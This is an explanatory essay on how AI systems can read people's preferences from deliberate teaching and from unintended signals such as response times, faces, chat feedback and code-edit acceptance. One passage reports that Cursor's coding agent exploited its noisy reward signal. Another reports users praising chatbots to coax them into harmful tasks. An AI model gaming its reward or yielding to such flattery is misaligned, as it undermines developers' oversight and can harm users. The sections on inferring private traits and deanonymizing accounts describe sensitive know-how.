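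For example, "some of the guests have left" is literally true even if they have all left. But a speaker who knew that would have said "all", so the listener concludes that some are still there. "Some" is like the pavement, which fits both hypotheses, and "all" is like the grass, which fits only one. This inference also depends on α. *Colors in Context* (2017) observes that the more reliably a speaker picks the best expression, the more a listener should read into a departure from it.

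### What people do when they are showing

Ho and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour when they want to teach. They recruited sixty people for each of two experiments and analysed the data from 59 and 58 of them. In the first, people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Those in the Do condition earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while those in the Show condition earned one that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Some routes revealed the goal better than others. For example, people could reach one goal by going up and then right, or right and then up, but moving right first was also a sensible start towards a different goal.

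For each goal where the choice of route mattered, people in the Show condition took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 in the Do condition. The Show group did this even though reaching the goal would have identified it anyway.

In the second experiment, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, and participants lost two points for stepping on a dangerous one. They knew which colours were safe. People in the Do condition took efficient routes. Those in the Show condition knew that someone else would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. They took detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles 1.38 times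 on average, compared with 0.10 in the Do condition.

An observer who thought these people were just heading for the goal might attribute the loops to carelessness. Ho and colleagues tested that explanation by fitting two models to the routes. The teaching model described the Show group better than a model of someone just doing the task, even when they allowed for more random behavior in the second model. The detours also helped an ordinary learning algorithm that assumed everyone was just doing the task. It worked out the tiles' values more accurately from the Show group's routes than from the Do group's. So a learner can benefit from teaching without knowing that the person is teaching.

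People don't always make those efforts. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) gave players eight seconds to collect objects of different values in *Show or Tell?*, and let some teachers replay each level while a learner watched. The teachers' own scores didn't count, so they could have picked up an object just to reveal what it was worth. Most played for the highest score, and their results did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone.

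Other teachers in the same study sent written messages, which conveyed more precise information when the teacher could see the learner's screen. When the teacher couldn't see the colours and shapes that the learner saw, learners who received messages scored 59 on average, the same as people with no teacher, while those who watched demonstrations scored 105. How well someone can inform another person depends on how well they understand what that person knows and sees, and users often have a poor understanding of what information an AI system has.

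### What an omission shows

As the pavement example shows, what people leave out is strong evidence only if they were trying to inform someone. Even young children seem to understand this. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection of the child's face. The experimenter told some children that she would show them how the toy worked, then pulled a tube to make it squeak. With others, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her pull the tube as if by accident and act surprised, and a fourth saw no demonstration. The children could then play as long as they liked.

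| How the child saw the squeak | Share of playing time spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | 68% | 0.72 |
| On purpose, then interrupted | 53% | 1.3 |
| By accident | 38% | 1.2 |
| Not at all | – | 1.15 |

A helpful teacher who knew about other functions would have shown them, so the children who had the full lesson had reason to think there weren't any. An accident gives no such reason, because nobody is choosing what to reveal. The interrupted lesson distinguishes this explanation from the simpler one that children just copy what adults show them on purpose. The children whose lesson was interrupted saw the same deliberate demonstration, but the interruption explained why the experimenter had shown them nothing else.

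In a second experiment, with 64 children, those who overheard the experimenter teaching another child found 0.75 other functions on average, close to the 0.50 found by children she taught directly. Children who overheard her giving the same lesson to their parent found 1.31, and those who saw her squeak the toy for her own enjoyment found 1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children expect a teacher to fit the lesson to what the listener knows, and assume that other children know about as much as they do but that adults know more. They could not rule out that the children paid less attention when the experimenter was teaching a parent. If their explanation is right, a voice assistant that overhears one person instructing another should be cautious about drawing conclusions from what the speaker leaves out, since both people may already know it.

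A later study, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, found that instruction narrowed children's exploration only when a demonstration came before it. This fits the same account, because without a demonstration the teacher has not selected anything for children to interpret.

Adults also make allowances for speakers who may not have chosen their words freely. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a speaker looked into a refrigerator and mentioned the bananas and apples but not the pears. People attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when English was not the speaker's native language.

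AI systems face the same problem with instructions. Alice forgot to mention the vase, and a robot that assumed her instruction covered everything she cared about would have wrongly concluded that the vase didn't matter.

Behaviour logs need even more care. When the user at 3 a.m. asks only for help with a letter, the assistant can reasonably infer that they aren't asking for advice about anything else, because asking was an obvious option. But if the log had shown no long pauses, that would be evidence of calm only to the extent that distress tends to cause pauses, since people don't generally type steadily to communicate that they are calm.

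### Which mistake is worse?

An AI system often can't tell whether someone is teaching or just doing a task, so it may mistake one for the other. Milli and Dragan call a person who is simply pursuing a goal literal, and a person who is teaching pedagogic. They use the same words for robots, according to which kind of person the robot assumes it is watching. They prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof covers any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff, U(person, robot), and it has three steps:

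1. U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person.
2. U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would.
3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic), because the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person.

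Steps 2 and 3 together give U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic), which is the result.

The pavement example shows why this is plausible. If a robot mistakes a teacher for an ordinary walker, it ends up two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden, which is true, and at worst it may ask an unnecessary question. If it mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden as soon as it sees the person on the pavement. It will be wrong a third of the time and see no reason to ask.

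However, the proof compares the payoffs of the two mismatched pairs, not the loss from each mistake. Payoffs of 10, 5, 5 and 4, in the order of the three steps, satisfy every inequality, but taking a teacher literally then loses 5, while taking a literal person for a teacher loses only 1. If nearly all users were careful teachers, a pedagogic robot could still be the better choice.

Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on the behaviour of the sixty people in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. Each robot had to work out from a person's route which of eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. As the proof predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic robot even with people who were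 teaching, although its advantage there was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better, as expected, with simulated teachers that followed the teaching model exactly.

Part of the explanation may be that people don't always teach when asked to. In the Show condition, the teaching model fitted only 70% of people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which the other 30% behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways too.

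A mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted people's moves much better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture guessed the true values no better. Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can even lead to worse conclusions about what people want. It may better predict moves that only one preference would produce, which are easy to interpret anyway, but lead to worse guesses about preferences when a move is ambiguous.

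A learner can gain a lot when its assumptions about the teacher are correct. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), artificial teachers picked demonstrations that best distinguished one goal from the others, and some learners took this into account, which was particularly useful when there were only a few demonstrations. But with real people, interpreting demonstrations literally looks safer by default. A robot should draw strong conclusions from what someone didn't do only if it has good reason to think the person was teaching, knew the answer and was free to show more.

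Conversation is different, because people routinely choose their words for a listener. An assistant that ignored this would keep misunderstanding them.

### Can language models make these inferences?

Language models seem to be good at choosing what to tell a learner. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, showed models a network of paths with points along the way, together with the route a learner had taken. The models could then reveal one connection to help the learner do better. Most chose much as an ideal teacher would, by working out from the route which connections the learner didn't know. Some of the people who had done the same task used cruder rules, such as pointing out the connection with the most points.

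Interpreting what people say appears to be harder. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies the expectation that people will say something worth hearing. In an earlier experiment, people read a text-message exchange about the price of socks and tended to find a startling price easier to read than an ordinary one, presumably because someone had bothered to mention it. Liu and colleagues tested how much GPT-5 and two Qwen models expected various details. The models favoured the unusual detail when the text described a character as surprising, but none did so when the only clue was that one person had chosen to tell another about it.

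*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including GPT-5.4, on conclusions that speakers imply without stating. The best models matched people at inferring "not all" from "some". But two models gave the right answer every time even after the researchers removed the speaker's words, so a high score on these items doesn't show that a model is reasoning about why the speaker chose "some". On implied meanings from real conversations, the best model was right 60% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

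Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared deliberate and unintended information. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, to estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a noisy picture contained. Each model then saw another player's number, presented either as advice or as an answer the model had "spied". Both models moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice. People in the original experiment did too, but the difference was small. They moved 37% of the way towards a spied answer and 34% of the way towards advice.

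Knowing that someone meant to inform can weaken evidence as well as strengthen it, because an adviser may want to mislead. The models did shift their judgments more when the two players were cooperating than when they were competing, but they took motives into account much less in realistic settings. When Wu and colleagues gave them 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, their judgments of the products had a correlation of less than 0.2 with those of a rational listener who allowed for the speaker's motives. Prompts that drew attention to those motives brought the models' judgments considerably closer to the rational listener's.

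## What can AI systems read from signals people do not mean to send?

The rug example used invented figures for how often an owner flinches, 70% of the time when something that matters is at risk and 30% when nothing is. Researchers have measured how informative several real kinds of leak are. Most of their experiments report how well software predicts a label attached to each recording, such as "error" or "dissatisfied". A high score helps an AI system do what people want only if the label reflects the person's state and that state indicates what the person wants.

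### Brain responses to mistakes

When people see a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can detect a characteristic change in their brains' electrical activity. People produce this signal, called an error-related potential, without deciding to, and a robot could in principle learn from it even if nobody gave it deliberate feedback.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used these potentials to train a simulated robot arm to carry a can past obstacles to a goal. The recordings came from an older experiment in which twelve people watched a real robot that sometimes made mistakes. A classifier used two seconds of recording to estimate the probability p that the person had just seen an error. It was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people. The arm's total reward was its reward for the task itself plus 1 − p multiplied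 by a weight.

One comparison arm had only a sparse reward, which gave it points for finishing the task and deducted points for collisions. Another had a dense reward, which engineers designed to score how closely the arm followed a good path. Late in training, the success rate was 0% with the sparse reward, 39% with the brain signal, and 54% with the dense reward.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used recordings from the same twelve people to train a robot arm for longer on a similar task, and they varied the weight given to the brain signal in smaller steps.

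| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

Weighting the brain signal heavily was worse than not using it, apparently because it made the arm too cautious. In the other experiment, the best weight was 0.7, the highest of the three tested. The two weights aren't directly comparable, since the second experiment used a reward of 0.5 − p, but they suggest that designers will have to find the right weight for each task by trial and error. Success rates also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 40 percentage points in both experiments.

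More importantly, nobody watched the simulated arm. Both experiments replayed old recordings of people reacting to a different robot, and neither paper explains how the software matched recordings to the arm's moves. If it played an "error" recording whenever the arm made what the designers counted as a mistake, the results show that a learning algorithm can learn from a noisy version of the designers' own judgment, not that the twelve people would have approved of the arm's behaviour. Kim, Shin and Lee motivate their work by saying that people like robots to keep well clear of obstacles, but the participants had no chance to express that preference about the simulated arm.

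Even with a live audience, the label would be a problem, because the classifier learned to recognise responses to a robot that did something unexpected. An owner might respond similarly to a robot that surprised them by finding a better route.

### Response times

People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option. As *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) notes, users who strongly prefer to skip a product usually skip it fast. Psychologists commonly explain this with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence drifts towards one option at a rate v, the difference in value between the two options, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold b. The model gives the probability of choosing the better option and the average time taken:

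P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

If b is 1.25, doubling v from 2 to 4 raises the probability only from 99.3% to almost 100%, so an observer would need hundreds of choices to notice the difference. But the average response time halves, from 0.62 to 0.31. Response times therefore add the most information when preferences are strong.

Response times could also help in pooling people's ratings, because a majority vote ignores how strongly each person prefers an answer. If sixty raters slightly prefer answer A and forty strongly prefer answer B, A wins, even if B would satisfy people more on average. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. The proof assumes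 that everybody follows the drift-diffusion model with the same threshold, meaning that they are all equally cautious.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The method scored 0.998 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the group's average preference, a small gain over the roughly 0.993 scored using choices alone. They calculated that average from the same people's choices, so the test could not show whether response times can correct mistaken conclusions drawn from choices about what people prefer.

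Response times have been less useful for rating chatbots. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) developed a method that treats a rater's faster choices as stronger preferences. With simulated response times, it matched the standard method using 61% to 83% as much data. But it performed poorly with real response times from 227 crowdworkers, even though it compared each worker's times only with their own. The workers were also filling in categories and justifying their choices, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength of preference. Agreement between raters was a much better guide to strength of preference, and using it raised the model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points.

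A fast response can also mean that someone didn't consider the options. In pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), programmers who rejected a suggestion within 0.3 seconds were consistently dismissing it blindly. A system that relied on the drift-diffusion model would count these rejections as some of the programmers' strongest preferences. Slow responses are just as ambiguous. The user who paused at 3 a.m. may have been struggling to choose between two wordings, or may have stepped away from the keyboard.

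### Gaze, faces and voices

Gaze is similarly linked to choice. In *Visual Fixations and the Computation and Comparison of Value in Simple Choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) tracked people's eyes as they chose between snacks, and found that they were more likely to choose the one they had looked at longer. But in the model that best explained the results, looking at a snack also made evidence in its favour build up faster. If so, gaze partly causes the choice it predicts, and a shopper's long look at flashy packaging is poor evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

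Facial reactions can provide usable feedback. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed people watching a software agent play a game. They trained a network to estimate from the viewers' faces how good or bad recent events had been, then used live reactions to improve the agent's play. Unlike in the brain-signal experiments, people watched the agent that was learning from them. But the researchers already knew what the viewers wanted, because they had given each viewer a stake in the agent's score.

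Outside such a game, a system has to work out what a face expresses. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that people express particular emotions with particular facial movements. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But they also express anger in many other ways, and scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating. How they express an emotion varies between cultures, between situations and even within one situation.

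Later work supports this conclusion. In *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness. On average, only about 13% of people who felt one of these emotions showed the full facial expression that theory predicts. Counting partial expressions raised the figure to about 23%.

Emotion-recognition software can still score very well, because tests often compare its output with an actor's instructions or an onlooker's opinion. Software trained on actors' faces learns what people do when asked to look angry. Voice recordings have the same problem, and the sound alone may not be enough to identify the state it expresses, as with soft laughter.

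Lie detection is even less reliable. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) examined 158 possible signs of lying, including fidgeting, pitch of voice and avoiding eye contact. Many had no detectable link with lying, and the typical link was very weak. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) found that people correctly distinguish lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. *Lessons from Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) argues that even the weak links between these signs and lying may be exaggerated, because small studies and selective publication tend to inflate effects. A tremor in a user's voice would therefore give an AI assistant very little reason to doubt "I'm fine."

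Suppose, however, that a rehabilitation robot has excellent software for detecting grimaces of pain on camera as it helps a patient bend a knee after surgery. The software's labels match those of trained observers 95% of the time, and the patient confirms that the pain is real. But the patient wants to walk again and would choose to stop at only one painful repetition in ten, so a robot that stopped at every grimace would usually act against the patient's wishes. Detecting pain more accurately would not help, because being in pain does not mean the patient wants to stop.

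### Feedback in conversations

Chat logs contain much more usable information than faces do, partly because users mean to send much of it. Researchers use the term "implicit feedback" for anything a user does other than rating an answer. This includes rephrasing a question or abandoning a conversation, but also deliberate corrections such as "that's wrong, use the other formula".

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied how 372 Google programmers wrote to a coding assistant over nine weeks. A language model classified the tone of each follow-up request as positive, negative or neutral. It labeled about 8% of roughly 36,000 turns positive or negative, while users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only 0.6%. In a sample with equal numbers from each category, the model's label matched the final human judgment 75% of the time, compared with about a third for random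 guessing. At first the model often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so the researchers added a step to separate the users' own words from the error logs.

The human judges were also reading the text, so this test mainly shows that software can detect the tone a reader would detect. Nam and colleagues checked what users felt by looking at whether those users came back. Programmers who had sounded happier in the first four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who returned. Nam and colleagues recommend using tone to find conversations worth studying rather than as a measure of satisfaction on its own.

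Praise can be hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, analysed two large collections of chatbot conversations and found that users often praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. Some were trying to talk the model into harmful tasks and used praise as encouragement. The praise showed that these users approved, but training a model to get more praise of this kind would teach it to comply with such requests.

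Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They gave a stronger model the user's complaint, had it write a better answer, and trained another model on the results. This helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Detecting feedback was also difficult. On fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none.

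Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such feedback is more useful than these results suggest. They asked models to revise answers with and without seeing the user's feedback. In 1,000 examples from real conversations, the feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model, and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, so earlier studies that relied on AI judges may have underrated feedback.

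The figures from real conversations are less reliable than they seem. A revision counted as a success if it addressed the user's complaint, which is much easier for a model that has read the complaint. The automatic check also agreed poorly with a human annotator (kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers got better evidence by inserting known errors into answers. On those answers, the check agreed well with a human (kappa of 0.81), and feedback raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

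Both papers also depend heavily on users saying what is wrong, which limits what they can show about unintended signals. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded about half of the feedback from real conversations because it would not apply to other people asking the same question. For example, someone who asked for a pasta recipe might add that it should be vegan.

### Accepting, ignoring and undoing

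Coding tools provide the clearest examples of learning from revealing actions, since programmers accept a suggestion in order to use it and not to praise it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company Cursor trains a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, the model earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if they reject it, and gets 0 if it suggests nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

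0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to stay silent when p is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement was that they had fewer bad ones to ignore.

Cursor's larger coding agent learns from how users respond to its work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues treat edits that stay in the code as a good sign and dissatisfied follow-ups from users as a bad one. When they compared versions on real users, the new version's edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The new version was also about 10% faster, which may explain some of the change. The researchers describe the training signal as noisy, and the agent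 found ways to exploit it.

Whether a programmer keeps an edit is probably better evidence than whether they accepted it, since they have had time to find out if it works. Acceptance partly reflects habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers tended to accept more suggestions if they had accepted more in the past, and even if they had older versions of their editing software. Rejection can depend on how researchers define it. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) recorded a rejection after thirty seconds of inactivity, so it would have counted one when a programmer stopped to take a phone call.

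### Personal traits in ordinary text

People also give away facts about themselves that have nothing to do with the task. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where these turns are common. The researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles and eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth the cost of human readers.

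"Right" here means that the model's guess matched the label researchers gave the profile after reading it, without asking the Reddit user. If the model and the researchers both label someone who writes about engines as a man, the guess counts as right even if the user is a woman.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) avoided this problem by comparing a model's guesses with what people reported about themselves. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users stated their age, gender or similar facts. Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, then guessed three traits from the remaining messages. The scores below are F1 scores, which are higher when a model finds more of a group's members and wrongly includes fewer other people. A perfect score is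 1.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama was good at guessing countries, partly because Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, but it was hardly better than the simpler model at guessing age. Its errors also fell unevenly across groups, which the averages don't show. Llama identified only half of the women as women and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. In its explanations, it often treated technical questions as a sign of a young, male or Western user, so it placed many Nigerian and Pakistani programmers in the United States or Britain. An assistant that adapted to such guesses would serve people worst when they differed most from the stereotype. Even if it guessed someone's gender or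 age correctly, it would learn little about what that person wanted from a conversation.

Newer systems can also identify individual writers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested a method for matching accounts on the technology forum Hacker News with LinkedIn profiles. When 99% of the proposed matches had to be correct, the method found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an earlier approach. On a harder task, linking Reddit users' accounts across film forums, it found only 2.8%.

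### The alternative of asking

Zaman and Garimella got the correct answers from a short survey. For a trait such as age, a single question is more accurate than months of chat history, and it lets the person decline to answer. But answers can be wrong because people forget things, as Alice forgot the vase, or are being polite, like the visitor who claimed to enjoy the crofter's cooking. People are also bad at rating some things on a scale. When Kaufmann and colleagues used raters' statements of whether their preferences were slight or clear, the model's score rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

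The main cost of asking is interruption, which is probably why Google's programmers rated so few answers. A system can weigh this cost against the cost of a mistake. If it would be wrong with probability e₁ when relying on a leak and e₂ when relying on an answer, a mistake costs L and a question costs c, then asking is worthwhile when

(e₁ − e₂) × L > c

If an unintended signal is misleading 20% of the time and an answer to a question 2% of the time, asking is worthwhile when a mistake is more than about five and a half times as bad as an interruption. A mistake usually isn't that bad when an AI suggests a line of code that a programmer can ignore. Nobody could answer a question about each of the 150,000 steps for which Kim, Shin and Lee trained their robot arm, though wearing a cap with 32 electrodes is also inconvenient. But the patient with the painful knee could tell the robot in a few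 seconds whether to carry on.

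## Do unintended signals stay honest once an AI system acts on them?

Unintended signals may become less honest once people know that an AI system acts on them. These signals are usually thought to be more honest than words because people can lie but can't easily control their blushes, pauses and habits. Goffman's crofter's wife checked what her guest said by watching how fast he lifted his fork. He didn't know she was watching it. If he had known that she invited fast eaters back, he might have eaten faster.

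An AI system that acts on unintended signals creates the same problem. People have a reason to sigh if sighing brings help, and to avoid long pauses if pausing brings unwelcome questions about their wellbeing. Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals, which also act on what other animals give away.

### Cues, evolved signals and coercion

The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper define an evolved signal as an act or bodily structure that changes how other organisms behave, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the receivers' response also evolved. This is the standard definition, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes it. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) uses the last two conditions to distinguish evolved signals from cues and coercion.

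| | Did the behaviour evolve because of its effect on others? | Did their response evolve too? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved signal | Yes | Yes | A dog bares its teeth and a rival backs off |
| Cue | No | Yes | A mouse moves the grass as it feeds and an owl notices |
| Coercion | Yes | No | One animal shoves another out of the way |

The owl example comes from Billings and Blumstein (2019), in *Communication*. The owl can rely on the moving grass because mice have to push through grass to feed, and no mouse gains by making an owl think it is there. Selection might favour mice that disturb the grass less, which would make the cue fainter, but not mice that produce it falsely.

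Leaks resemble cues, but whether something is a leak depends on what the person intends, while whether it is a cue depends on how it evolved. Smit counts the human blush as an evolved signal that began as a bodily side effect of emotion and came to display embarrassment. A blush is still a leak, because the person blushing doesn't mean it as a message.

### How a cue becomes an evolved signal

A dog has to uncover its teeth before it can bite. Rivals that noticed the teeth could flee before they got hurt, so a dog could win a contest by baring its teeth without biting. Selection then turned the movement into a threat display, a process biologists call ritualisation. Smit's other example is urine, which frightened animals released when they strayed from the centre of their territory. Other animals took it as a sign that the owner was nearby, and it evolved into a way of marking boundaries.

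The same benefit that turns a cue into an evolved signal also makes the signal worth faking. Smit imagines a population in which animals threaten only when they are about to attack, and rivals always retreat from a threat. An animal that threatened all the time would win every contest. Its descendants would spread, and rivals would eventually do better by ignoring threats.

Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, worked out when a cue can stay informative despite this. In their model, males differ in quality, q, which females cannot see. Females can see a trait, such as tail length, and infer quality from it. Each male also has a tail length that would suit him best if no female were looking, for instance because it is best for flying. This length, n, increases with quality:

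n(q) = n₀ + s(q − q₀)

Here q₀ is the lowest quality, n₀ is the best length for a male of that quality, and s is the slope, which shows how strongly the original cue reflects quality. A male with tail length a, whom females take to have quality p, has fitness

exp(λp) × exp(−½ × ((a − n(q)) / σ)²)

The first part is the benefit of impressing females, and λ sets its size. The second part is the penalty for departing from his own best length, and this penalty is smaller when σ is large.

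As long as the slope is positive, the model has a stable outcome in which better males have longer tails and females judge them correctly. A poor male could grow a tail as long as a better male's, but that length would be further from the one that suits him, so it would harm him more.

Honest signalling may still harm males, because all but the poorest grow tails longer than is best for flying. If λ and σ are both 1, the excess in the best males approaches 1/s, where s is the slope. For these males, one more unit of tail raises apparent quality by about 1/s but does harm equal to the excess they already have, so they gain nothing by going beyond that point. The excess approaches 0.5 when the slope is 2, and 2 when the slope is 0.5. A strong cue therefore hardly changes when males start to benefit from it, while a weak one becomes greatly exaggerated. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that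 this may be why barn swallows have modest tails and peacocks have enormous ones. If males don't benefit from exaggeration, tail length remains a cue.

Signals stay honest more easily in the model because it assumes that males differ only in quality. If some mediocre males could grow long tails easily for reasons unrelated to quality, females could no longer tell them from the best males by their tails.

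### What keeps a signal honest

Shared interest is the simplest support for honesty. Someone who sees you hunting for your keys and points to them usually has no reason to mislead you. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) simulated the evolution of robots in pairs. Only one robot in each pair could detect food, and both did well only if the other robot found it. The first could vary the strength of a signal it sent from their nest, but the second came to rely instead on when its partner returned, which was earlier if the food was nearby.

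This timing began as a cue and became the basis of communication in nearly all of the 40 populations. By the end, the second robot spent 47% of the scored time at the food, compared with at most 20% when the pair could not communicate. But the convenient timing cue had kept a better method from developing. When Bernard and colleagues made the timing uninformative, the robots evolved to use signal strength, which worked slightly better (51%) but took 42 times as long to get started.

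A signal can also be honest because others are physically unable to fake it. Biologists call such a signal an index. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a nightclub bouncer who flexes his biceps. A weak man can flex too, but his biceps will look smaller.

Finally, a signal can be honest because faking it is less worthwhile for some senders than for others, as with the tails. Biologists have argued for fifty years about what this requires. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that signals are reliable because they burden the sender, even wastefully. On this view, a peacock's tail shows quality because only a good male could survive with it. Many biologists rejected the idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that he said vindicated it.

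Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. In their reading, each male invests in display only as much as benefits him, given his condition, which is efficient rather than wasteful. The displays stay honest because cheats would lose too much by faking them, while honest senders may lose little or nothing. Biernaskie and colleagues, who include Grafen, still speak of handicaps, but they agree that a signal can be honest even if honest senders lose little by it, provided that faking it would lose them too much. For anyone designing an AI system, the important point is the one both groups accept, that a signal isn't trustworthy just because the person loses something by producing it.

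In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022), Számadó, Samu and Takács tested this with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer assigned some players high quality and others low quality. Each of these players sent one of two symbols to a receiver, who decided whether to give them a resource. All the senders wanted the resource, but the receiver earned money only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing it to low-quality ones. Success was worth 1,200 forints.

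| Extra cost of one symbol over the other | Honest choices by senders | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for everyone | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 forints for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

Receivers did better than guessing only in the last condition. Számadó and colleagues also varied whether high-quality players paid 100 forints for the more expensive symbol, used it free or received 100 forints for using it. This did not significantly affect honesty, which counts against the handicap principle. Even in the best condition, signals were far from fully honest, and receivers made the wrong decision 42% of the time.

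### A sigh that brings help

Suppose a voice assistant gives extra help to people who sigh. Before anyone knows this, 80% of the people who need help sigh, and so do 20% of the people who don't need it. If half of all users need help, someone who sighs has an 80% chance of needing it.

Now suppose people find out, and half of those who don't need help and don't sigh start sighing. The share of sighers among people who don't need help rises from 20% to 60%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, and the probability that a person who sighs needs help falls to 57%. If half of the silent people who do need help also start sighing, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and if everyone sighs, it is 1, so a sigh gives no evidence of need.

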